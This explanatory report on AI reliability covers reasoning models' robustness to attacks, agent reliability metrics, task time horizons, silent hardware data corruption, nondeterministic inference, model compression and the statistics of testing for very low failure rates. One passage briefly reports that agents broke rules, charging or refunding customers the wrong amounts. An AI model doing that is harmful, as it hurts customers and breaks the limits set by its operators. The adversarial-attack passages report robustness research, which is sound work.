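Developers can also use more compute when a model runs. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and writing more steps often improves the answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that longer reasoning also makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. For many attacks, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had not been trained against those attacks. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, saw similar gains in smaller, openly available models, but also found that longer reasoning makes a model less robust if the attacker has access to the intermediate steps.

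Images were one of the exceptions. According to McDonald and colleagues, the most reasoning that OpenAI's team tried cut the success rate of an image attack only from 46 to 39 percent. McDonald's team suspected that reasoning can't help much when a model has misperceived the picture, and they tested this on models with different amounts of adversarial training. In one experiment, an attacker adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about the object in it. They then added an instruction to the prompt that contradicted the wrong answer, and repeated it five times as a crude way of using more compute. The number of steps the attacker needed rose from 25 to 63 for the model with the most adversarial training, but only from about 6 to 7 for the model with none.

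A second experiment used 200 altered photographs and asked the models to reason before they classified each one.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0% | 27.5% |

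McDonald and colleagues report a significant benefit only for the two models with adversarial training. This result depends on their strict significance threshold of p < 0.01. At the more common 0.05, the benefit would also be significant for LLaVA-v1.5 and the Qwen model, so this experiment supports their theory less firmly than the first.

The two largest models did worst, but they had to choose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so it is fairer to compare each model with its own score on the unaltered photographs. Without reasoning, the Qwen model scored 44 points lower on the altered photographs and the Llama model 36.5 points lower, while the heavily trained model's score did not fall. Tens of billions of parameters did not make up for the missing training. But the training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, where the heavily trained model scored 62 percent without reasoning,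 compared with 69.5 percent for the version without that training.

### Agents and the meaning of reliability

An agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task, such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Developers usually report the share of tasks it completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this share leaves out most of what safety engineers mean by reliability. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics to measure them.

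Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. For each task, the researchers took the share of successful runs, *p*, and scored the outcome as (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Two agents can both succeed in 80 percent of their runs and get very different scores. If one fails the same fifth of the tasks every time, it scores 1, and a user can learn not to give it those tasks. The other might fail a random fifth of the time on every task, in which case it scores only 0.36 and the user can't avoid its failures by choosing tasks. Other consistency metrics compare the actions the agent took and the resources it used.

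Robustness is the accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change, as a fraction of its normal accuracy. To measure it, the researchers reworded instructions, changed the format of data and made tools fail 20 percent of the time. Predictability is how well an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. The researchers had each agent rate its confidence after every task, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if its ratings are higher for its successes than for its failures. An agent that gives a rating of 80 percent every time and is right 80 percent of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its ratings can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

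The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall score because averages hide rare disasters. An agent that did the most serious kind of harm in one task out of 100 would still have a safety score of 0.99.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over that period. Overall reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration got much better, and recent models broke fewer rules, although they still charged or refunded the wrong amounts. Most models recovered well from broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.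 Discrimination improved on customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Runs still varied when the researchers switched off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. Tiny numerical differences in the computers' calculations were enough to change the course of some runs. Inconsistency therefore seems harder to remove from an agent that takes many steps than from a model that gives a single answer.

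The gap between accuracy and reliability comes partly from how the metrics work. Suppose an older agent fails a task on all five attempts and a newer one succeeds on three of five. Accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 60 percent, but the consistency score drops from 1 to 0.04. The newer agent is more useful but harder to predict. A reliability score can therefore stay flat while the failure rate falls sharply.

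The study has other limitations. The customer service results rest on only 26 tasks, and the researchers tried only one set of supporting software per benchmark and used another AI model to judge whether agents had broken the rules. Rabanser and colleagues also say their scores do not measure reliability in the classical sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. Calculating that probability would require an agreed definition of failure and a known mix of tasks, and neither exists for agents.

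In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they might be wrong if accuracy became so high that the pattern of the remaining failures stopped mattering. They think this would take between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy for an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting, and they doubt that current agents are on course for it. They also point out that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't believe it because, like Karpathy, they expect each extra nine (going from 99 to 99.9 percent, for example) to be about as hard as the last.

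### How success falls with the length of a task

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more for a 50 percent chance of success, but only 3 hours 6 minutes for 80 percent.

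A simple model from reliability engineering shows how fast the horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises. Assume that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, however long it has been going. This is a constant hazard, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that AI agents may roughly follow it. If *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

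success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A task twice as long as *h* has a 25 percent chance of success, because the agent has to survive two half-lives in a row. Turning the formula round gives the longest task an agent can do at a success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

| Success rate | Longest task if the half-life is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |
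| 99.999% | 0.8 seconds |

By this calculation, an agent that succeeds half the time on software development tasks of two working days would reach the lower end of the Princeton researchers' reliability range only on tasks of little more than a minute.

METR's measured 80 percent horizon is about two hours shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts, possibly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If some three-hour tasks are easy for an agent and others are nearly impossible, it will fail more of them than the model predicts, while still completing some very long tasks that suit it. The model's prediction of 14 minutes for the 99 percent horizon may then be too long. An S-shaped logistic curve through METR's two figures would put it at about 4 minutes.

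Neither number was measured, and the 16-hour half-life is uncertain. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable results beyond 16 hours, so the true half-life may be longer. A longer half-life would lengthen the horizons in the table in proportion and widen the gap between the constant-hazard prediction and the measured 3 hours 6 minutes. That gap makes it risky to calculate a 99 percent horizon from a 50 percent one.

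A half-life of 16 hours corresponds to a hazard of 0.043 per hour, or one failure in about 23 hours of work. The loosest limit for a continuously operating function under IEC 61508 is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, more than 4,000 times lower. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because METR counts hours of human work, which an agent may finish much faster, and most failed software tasks endanger nobody. If they were comparable, the half-life would have to double about twelve times to meet the limit. That may be achievable if horizons keep growing exponentially, so there is a reasonable argument that scaling could close the gap. But METR measures horizons at 50 and 80 percent success, and the chance of failing a very short task may not fall as quickly.

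### From laboratory gains to rare failures

Laboratory experiments measure how often a system fails under an unusual condition, but not how often it meets that condition in use. Suppose that a certain kind of distortion affects one in 10,000 images from a vehicle's camera, and that the network misreads 40 percent of those, or 40 per million images overall. On Zimmerli's line, a network with ten times the parameters would misread about 27 percent of the distorted images, or 27 per million overall. A tenfold reduction to 4 per million, one extra nine of reliability, would require increasing the network from 36 million parameters to about 18 billion. That is six times the size of the largest model tested, in a range where the line is close to no longer holding.

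The results for the retrained image model and Howe's classifiers suggest that training on the distortion itself could achieve more than scaling, with a much smaller model. But the protection can be narrow, as the tests with new colours and with strings at the start of a message show. Scale helps most when combined with this kind of training, since larger models learn from fewer examples and cope somewhat better with variations on them. A larger model gives much less assurance about conditions that nobody has thought to include in training.

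The chance of failure is also a poor measure of harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most are benign but a few are catastrophic. A larger model could eliminate thousands of harmless mistakes, and look far better in any of these experiments, without preventing the few catastrophic ones. It could also prevent the catastrophic failures but still make the harmless mistakes, and the tests would be just as unlikely to reveal the improvement. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks give 825 attempts per model. If an agent failed catastrophically once in 10,000 attempts, there would be a 92 percent chance of seeing no such failure in those 825.

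People also use better models differently. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can be a good assistant but unacceptable without a reviewer. If its success rate rises to 99 percent and its owner stops checking the work, it makes a tenth as many mistakes, but all of them now reach the customer, the database or the machine. The failure rate therefore rises if the reviewer used to catch more than 90 percent of the mistakes.

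## Faults in the computing hardware itself

The experiments described so far assume that the computer performs a model's calculations correctly. Chips rarely make errors, but large training runs use so many chips for so long that faults are routine. A fault during training can change the model's parameters, though developers may still detect the damage when they test the finished model. A fault in a vehicle's onboard computer occurs after testing, so the vehicle must handle it while moving.

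### Silent data corruption

A faulty processor sometimes returns a wrong result and carries on without any error signal. This is called silent data corruption. Software engineers usually assume that a broken processor will crash or freeze instead. Memory in data centres has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a stored 0 that has turned into a 1, but much of the arithmetic circuitry has no equivalent protection. A tiny defect there might make a chip multiply certain pairs of numbers wrongly, perhaps only when the chip is hot or its voltage drops.

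Facebook (now Meta) began investigating the problem in 2018, and its engineers reported in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) that they had found hundreds of defective processors. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case in which rows went missing from a database. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) a few defective cores (the processing units within a chip) per several thousand machines.

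*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and it hasn't materially improved in recent generations despite more factory testing. Meta (2025) also gives a rate of about one device per thousand, compared with one per million for radiation-induced bit flips.

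These figures are shares of chips, not failure rates, because they don't include how often a defective chip makes a mistake. Google also measured this, and among AI chips already known to be defective, the median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of operation, or one about every 45 days. Spread over a thousand chips, of which one is defective, this is roughly 900 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours. That average is misleading because all the errors come from one chip, and for its owner the defect is closer to a systematic failure than a random one.

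### How fleets find defective chips

Factories can rarely spend more than a few minutes testing each chip, and a defect may show up only with particular data or at a particular temperature. Large operators therefore keep testing chips after installing them. Meta uses three methods. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, so it covers the fleet within days. Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns in the errors that ordinary programs produce, without running any tests. Meta says Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41 percent.

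Google's experience also suggests that tests alone miss many defective machines. On one widely used server platform, a few days of testing before use found only 12 percent of the machines that turned out to be defective. Later tests found 29 percent, and monitoring for suspicious events found 49 percent. Checks that engineers had built into important software found the remaining 10 percent.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had similar trouble with the graphics processors (GPUs) that train its language models. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from its clusters and reported that standard stress tests miss more than 60 percent of such devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, while 40 percent appeared about a year after deployment.

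The two companies disagree about the cause. Google blames manufacturing defects, including some that get worse early in a chip's life, and doesn't think chips are wearing out from age. ByteDance blames cumulative wear from heavy use. ByteDance's sample is small (40 percent of 23 is about nine GPUs), and the companies studied different hardware, so both could be right. Either way, a chip can develop faults after passing its factory test, and a carmaker that tests each chip only once would miss them.

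Engineers may not suspect the hardware. At ByteDance, they once restarted training ten times from the same saved copy of a model. The loss jumped suddenly in six of the runs, at different points, and the others looked normal. A software bug would usually appear at the same point each time, so the engineers took the machines offline and found a defective GPU. The company now gives two groups of machines identical data and compares their results to find faulty machines. This works only if healthy machines produce exactly the same output, which takes some effort to arrange.

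### How faults add up in a training run

The GPUs in a large training run usually exchange results after every step, so one failure can stop all of them. The run then restarts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days in which Meta trained a language model with 405 billion parameters on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed about 78 percent of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

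Fifty-four days is 1,296 hours, so an unexpected interruption occurred every 3.1 hours on average. ByteDance's paper quotes 2.78 hours for hardware failures in this run, but that figure comes from dividing by all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones. Multiplying 3.1 hours by 16,000 gives about 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption, or between five and six years for a single GPU. This calculation charges every software bug and network fault to the GPUs, so the GPUs themselves are more reliable than that. By the counts in the log, they caused 268 of the interruptions, or 64 percent. (The text says 58.7 percent, apparently because of an error in one row of the table.)

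If interruptions are independent and each GPU has the same chance of causing one, the time between them is

time between interruptions = time per GPU ÷ number of GPUs

If each GPU fails on average once every 50,000 hours, a run on 480 GPUs should stop about every four days, and a run on 100,000 GPUs every half an hour. The first prediction is close to what happened in *LLM360 K2* (2025), which trained a language model on 480 GPUs and had hardware problems almost every week. The second is too optimistic, since Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at that size, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Restarting takes up to ten minutes, which would leave only 44 percent of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80 percent by dividing the GPUs into groups, so the other groups can keep training while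 one recovers.

Silent corruption caused only six of the Llama 3 interruptions, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but this figure includes only the cases that someone noticed. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors, and traced all of them to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to values above ten million.

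When a hardware fault crashes a training run, the crash costs money but doesn't make the finished model less safe, because training resumes from a good copy. Undetected corruption could make the model less safe.

### What corruption does to the model

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 15 defective machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order, so any difference in the results came from the defect.

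Most of the damage was mild. Each step of training adjusts the model's parameters using numbers called gradients, and even on the worst machine the error in the gradients was at most 5.1 percent of their overall size. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss on every defective machine was almost identical to the loss on the healthy machine it was paired with. But the parameters of the paired models drifted steadily apart, so the defective machines were producing different models with equally good loss curves.

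The researchers also used the machines to adapt an existing language model to several sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The exception was a model from one defective machine, which scored zero on a reading comprehension test because its loss had jumped shortly before training ended. The healthy machine's model scored 91 percent on that test. Models on other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered.

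A model that scores zero is easy to catch, but one with the usual accuracy and slightly different parameters is harder to judge, because the difference might affect rare cases that the test doesn't contain. Still, there is no particular reason to expect such a model to be worse. On the tests that Ma and colleagues report in detail, corruption changed no more of the answers than shuffling the training data did, except in the model that scored zero, and developers routinely accept the effects of shuffling.

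Some parts of training are more sensitive to hardware errors than others. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately introduced errors while training two small language models. Errors did lasting damage when they hit the calculations that determine which earlier words the model should attend to. Protecting the vulnerable parts added between 1.65 and 6.76 percent to the running time. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that it often helps to watch for suspicious updates and repeat the latest training step when one appears. Both methods add much less computation than running every calculation twice, but the largest model in either study had only about 1.3 billion parameters.

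### Bit flips on board

A car's computer can also have defective chips, and even healthy chips can suffer soft errors. A particle from cosmic rays or from the chip's own packaging can deposit enough charge to flip a bit without damaging the chip. An error in an intermediate result may last for a single camera frame, but if the flipped bit belongs to a stored parameter, the network will use the wrong value for every frame until the computer corrects or reloads it.

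Engineers measure such rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. For its most critical functions, the automotive standard ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10 FIT, or less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. At that limit, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would have three or four such failures a year. The target covers all the hardware that a function depends on, so the processor can use only part of the allowance.

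Most flipped bits do no harm, so the raw rate of flips can be much higher than the target. Suppose a chip has 5,000 flips per billion hours and error correction repairs 99 percent of them, leaving 50. If one in ten of those changes the network's output in a dangerous way, the chip contributes 5 FIT. Manufacturers can measure the raw rate by exposing chips to radiation, but to estimate how many flips are dangerous they need fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce errors and observe what happens.

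The effect of a bit flip depends greatly on which bit flips. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, in which some bits hold the digits and others, called the exponent, hold the scale. If the number 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a single flip can change it by at most 128 steps in a range of 256 values.

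A hardware defect often does more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA and university researchers, reports more than three million hours of simulations of permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Of the 600 million corrupted values recorded, 51 percent had become zero, 48 percent were wrong but looked like ordinary numbers, and only 1 percent were infinite or "not a number", the values that software most often checks for. Fewer than 40 percent of the bit-flip errors involved just one bit, and the exponent was the part of the number least often affected. Faults in the circuits that schedule work could corrupt 20 to 75 percent of the output from one of the GPU's processing blocks, while faults in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted less.

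Many fault-injection tools flip one random bit at a time, so their results may not apply to a chip with this kind of defect. NVIDIA's proportions might not apply to a car either, since particle strikes differ from permanent faults and a car's chip has a different design.

Doing every calculation twice and comparing the results detects errors, and doing it three times allows a majority vote to correct them. Checksums need less computation. When a computer multiplies a table of weights by a list of inputs, the outputs should add up to the same total as the table's column sums, each multiplied by the matching input. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. An engineer therefore has to choose how large a difference to allow, and risks missing errors if the tolerance is too loose or raising false alarms if it is too tight. Ma and colleagues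 found that checksums could not reliably detect the errors on their defective machines. Integers avoid this problem because adding them involves no rounding. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a method that uses exact integer checks to both detect and locate a wrong value, although a fault in the checking circuit can still raise a false alarm.

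Google's figure of roughly 900 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours is about 90 times the 10 FIT target. This comparison overstates the gap, because the target counts only dangerous failures that get past a car's safeguards, and Google's figure comes from data-centre chips. Still, it suggests that a carmaker can't install such a chip and assume it meets the target. Hardware faults are probably the smaller problem, though. The imaginary camera network in the first section, which got 3 percent of frames wrong while running on a perfect chip, caused 0.0054 hazards per hour, or 5.4 million FIT.

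### Identical inputs, different outputs

A computer can also give different answers to the same question when nothing is broken. Floating-point numbers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer drops the 0.1 because it can't store enough digits to include it in such a large number. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers that usually differ much less in size, and changing the order in which it adds them can alter the last few digits of the result.

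*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, argues that in language models the order of additions usually changes because the batch size changes. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the GPU divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had thought the order changed because a GPU's cores finish their work at unpredictable times. The article argues that this is rarely the reason, since the same calculation on the same GPU usually gives exactly the same result.

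He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but a language model chooses each word based on the ones before it, so a tiny numerical difference can lead to quite different text. Batching may be one source of the numerical differences that changed some of the agents' runs in the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

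Thinking Machines removed the variation by making the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests by about 60 percent, from 26 to 42 seconds. An earlier version took 55 seconds. The company had not put much work into optimising the method, so the slowdown could shrink. Exact repeatability may barely slow training. At ByteDance, Zheng, Wang and colleagues measured no loss of speed from it and found that it cut debugging time by 70 percent.

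Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a failure, find its cause, and detect a faulty chip by comparing its output with that of a healthy one. A car's computer serves only one vehicle, so its designers can keep the batch size fixed and avoid the variation that comes from changing it. Results may still differ after a change of chip or a software update.

### The trained model and the deployed model

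The model that runs in a product is often different from the one developers trained and tested in a data centre. A car has limited electrical power and little time to react. At 30 metres per second, it travels three metres for every extra tenth of a second its computer takes. Memory is another constraint. A network with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and reading all of them once per frame at ten frames a second means moving 200 gigabytes a second. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would cut both figures to a quarter.

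Quantisation rounds each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. If 8-bit values cover the range from −1 to 1, they are about 0.008 apart, so a parameter of 0.503 might become 0.502. Distillation goes further by training a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of the large one, so the two may share no parameters.

Developers often check a compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's, but two models can have the same accuracy and fail on different inputs. In a multiple-choice experiment, Ma and colleagues adapted the same language model twice on a healthy machine, changing only the order of the training examples. The two versions scored 37 and 39 percent on a set of mathematics questions but gave different answers to 57 percent of them. On a reading comprehension test, both scored about 90 percent and gave different answers to 7 percent of the questions. Neither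 version was compressed, and compression may cause less disagreement than this, but accuracy scores alone would not show how much it causes.

A compressed model can be almost as accurate as the original but fail dangerously far more often. For example, a large model might fail dangerously on one input in a million, and its compressed version might give a different answer on one input in a thousand. If all the changed answers are dangerous, the compressed model fails on about 1,001 inputs in a million, roughly a thousand times as often as the original. If none are, it may be just as safe. In either case, accuracy could change by at most 0.1 percentage points. To apply evidence about the large model to the compressed one, developers would have to show that the two disagree on far fewer than one input in a million, or that the disagreements are harmless.

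The same parameters can produce different results in different software. In some kinds of training, one program generates the model's answers and another uses them to update the model. Thinking Machines found that small numerical differences between the two programs could make training collapse partway through. Either applying a standard correction or making both programs produce exactly the same numbers prevented the collapse.

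Distillation also loses some of the benefit of scale, since smaller networks tended to be less robust to distorted photographs in tests by Zimmerli and colleagues. Training a small network to imitate a larger one might preserve some of the larger network's robustness, but developers would need to test the small network to find out.

Compression has some advantages for safety. A sum of integers is the same in any order, as long as it stays within the available range, so a model that uses integer arithmetic avoids the ordering problem and allows exact checksums. A smaller network also leaves more computing capacity for checks. Developers can avoid most of the gap in the evidence by running final tests on the compressed model, with the same kind of chip and software as the product. They then have to decide how much of that testing to repeat each time they retrain or recompress the model.

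## How much testing it takes to show a low failure rate

A developer has to know how long the first test should be before deciding how much of it to repeat. The calculation is short if the system has no failures during the test, and it shows why safety engineers have never been able to confirm the lowest failure rates by testing alone.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of causing a death in each mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

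(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, a developer needs a test so long that a car with rate *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(20) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The rule applies to both hours and demands. For the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it requires 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years for one airplane flying continuously. The fleet of 1,000 airplanes in the first section would need 1,000 years.

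*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied the rule to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars could do it in five months at the same pace, but the cars would already be in public use.

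More frequent events need less driving.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are the shortest possible tests, and safe cars often fail them. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22 percent for a car twice as safe and 74 percent for a car ten times as safe. If one death occurs, the developer needs about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

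Passing a test at 95 percent confidence means that a car with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of doing so well. It doesn't mean the car is 95 percent likely to be safe enough. The rule also assumes that the car doesn't change during the test and that the test roads are like the roads where people will use it, so a million miles of freeway driving is weak evidence of how safe the car is on city streets.

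### The limits described in 1993

Two papers published in 1993 describe the limits of such testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, uses the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its example is a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

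Developers usually fix the faults that testing reveals, which lowers the failure rate. Engineers use reliability growth models to fit a curve to this decline and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli applied the method to data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight computer's target after developers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

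Testers find the frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to appear, and removing it improves the program less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system that testers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

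Disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from a driverless car, follow a similar trend. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found the models useful for planning tests. But they warned against treating a falling rate as evidence of safety. As a car improves, its safety driver may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when needed. A company can also try to improve its figure by reducing disengagements rather than accidents.

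The best-known result from Littlewood and Strigini concerns a system that has never failed. Suppose it has run for a time *t*₀ without a failure, and that an observer had no reason beforehand to think any failure rate more likely than another. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is then

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Its chance of working for another 10,000 is one in 11. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before the chance of another billion was even.

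The result depends on the observer's initial ignorance, but real engineers know something about the systems they build. Even so, a good track record falls far short of supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours. By another formula in the same paper, if a team has met its reliability target in all of its ten previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is 11/12, or 92 percent. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate ultra-high reliability in systems that rely on complex software. Confidence in such reliability would require very strong beliefs before testing, and they saw little evidence to justify those beliefs.

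These arguments apply much more to some systems than to others. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that engineers can test a system in the ultrareliable range if it receives inputs rarely and each test is quick. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from more than a million years to 16 days. A reactor shutdown system is closer to this case than a car is. Showing that it fails in fewer than one demand in 10,000, the dangerous-failure limit for SIL 4, would take about 30,000 simulated demands with no failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at that level, although it recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

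Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the lowest failure probability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and how much testing they can afford. They reject other writers' reading of the 1993 work as setting a universal limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The limit has moved as computers have become cheaper, but requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per demand, while the target for a newer British design was 10⁻⁹.

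### Starting from beliefs one can defend

A Bayesian calculation combines test results with what an assessor believed before the test. It normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend beliefs this detailed, and if the test has no failures, small changes to the prior can greatly change the conclusion.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is below this target", rather than a full prior. Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test, and the assessor claims no more than that level of confidence.

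*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works through an example based on the RAND figures. A developer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate *ε* of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Before road testing, an assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets this target. The assessor wants to be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

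The worst prior puts the 90 percent at exactly *ε*, the highest rate that counts as meeting the target. It puts the other 10 percent just above *p*, because a car that narrowly misses the human standard is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. The initial odds in the car's favour are 9 to 1. A car with rate *ε* is more likely than one with rate *p* to complete *n* miles without a death, so such a run raises the odds to

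9 × e^(*n*(*p* − *ε*))

Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. Solving for *n* gives ln(19/9) ÷ (*p* − *ε*), or about 69 million miles. This is a quarter of the distance required under the zero-failure rule. The saving comes entirely from the initial belief, as the formula shows when that belief is varied.

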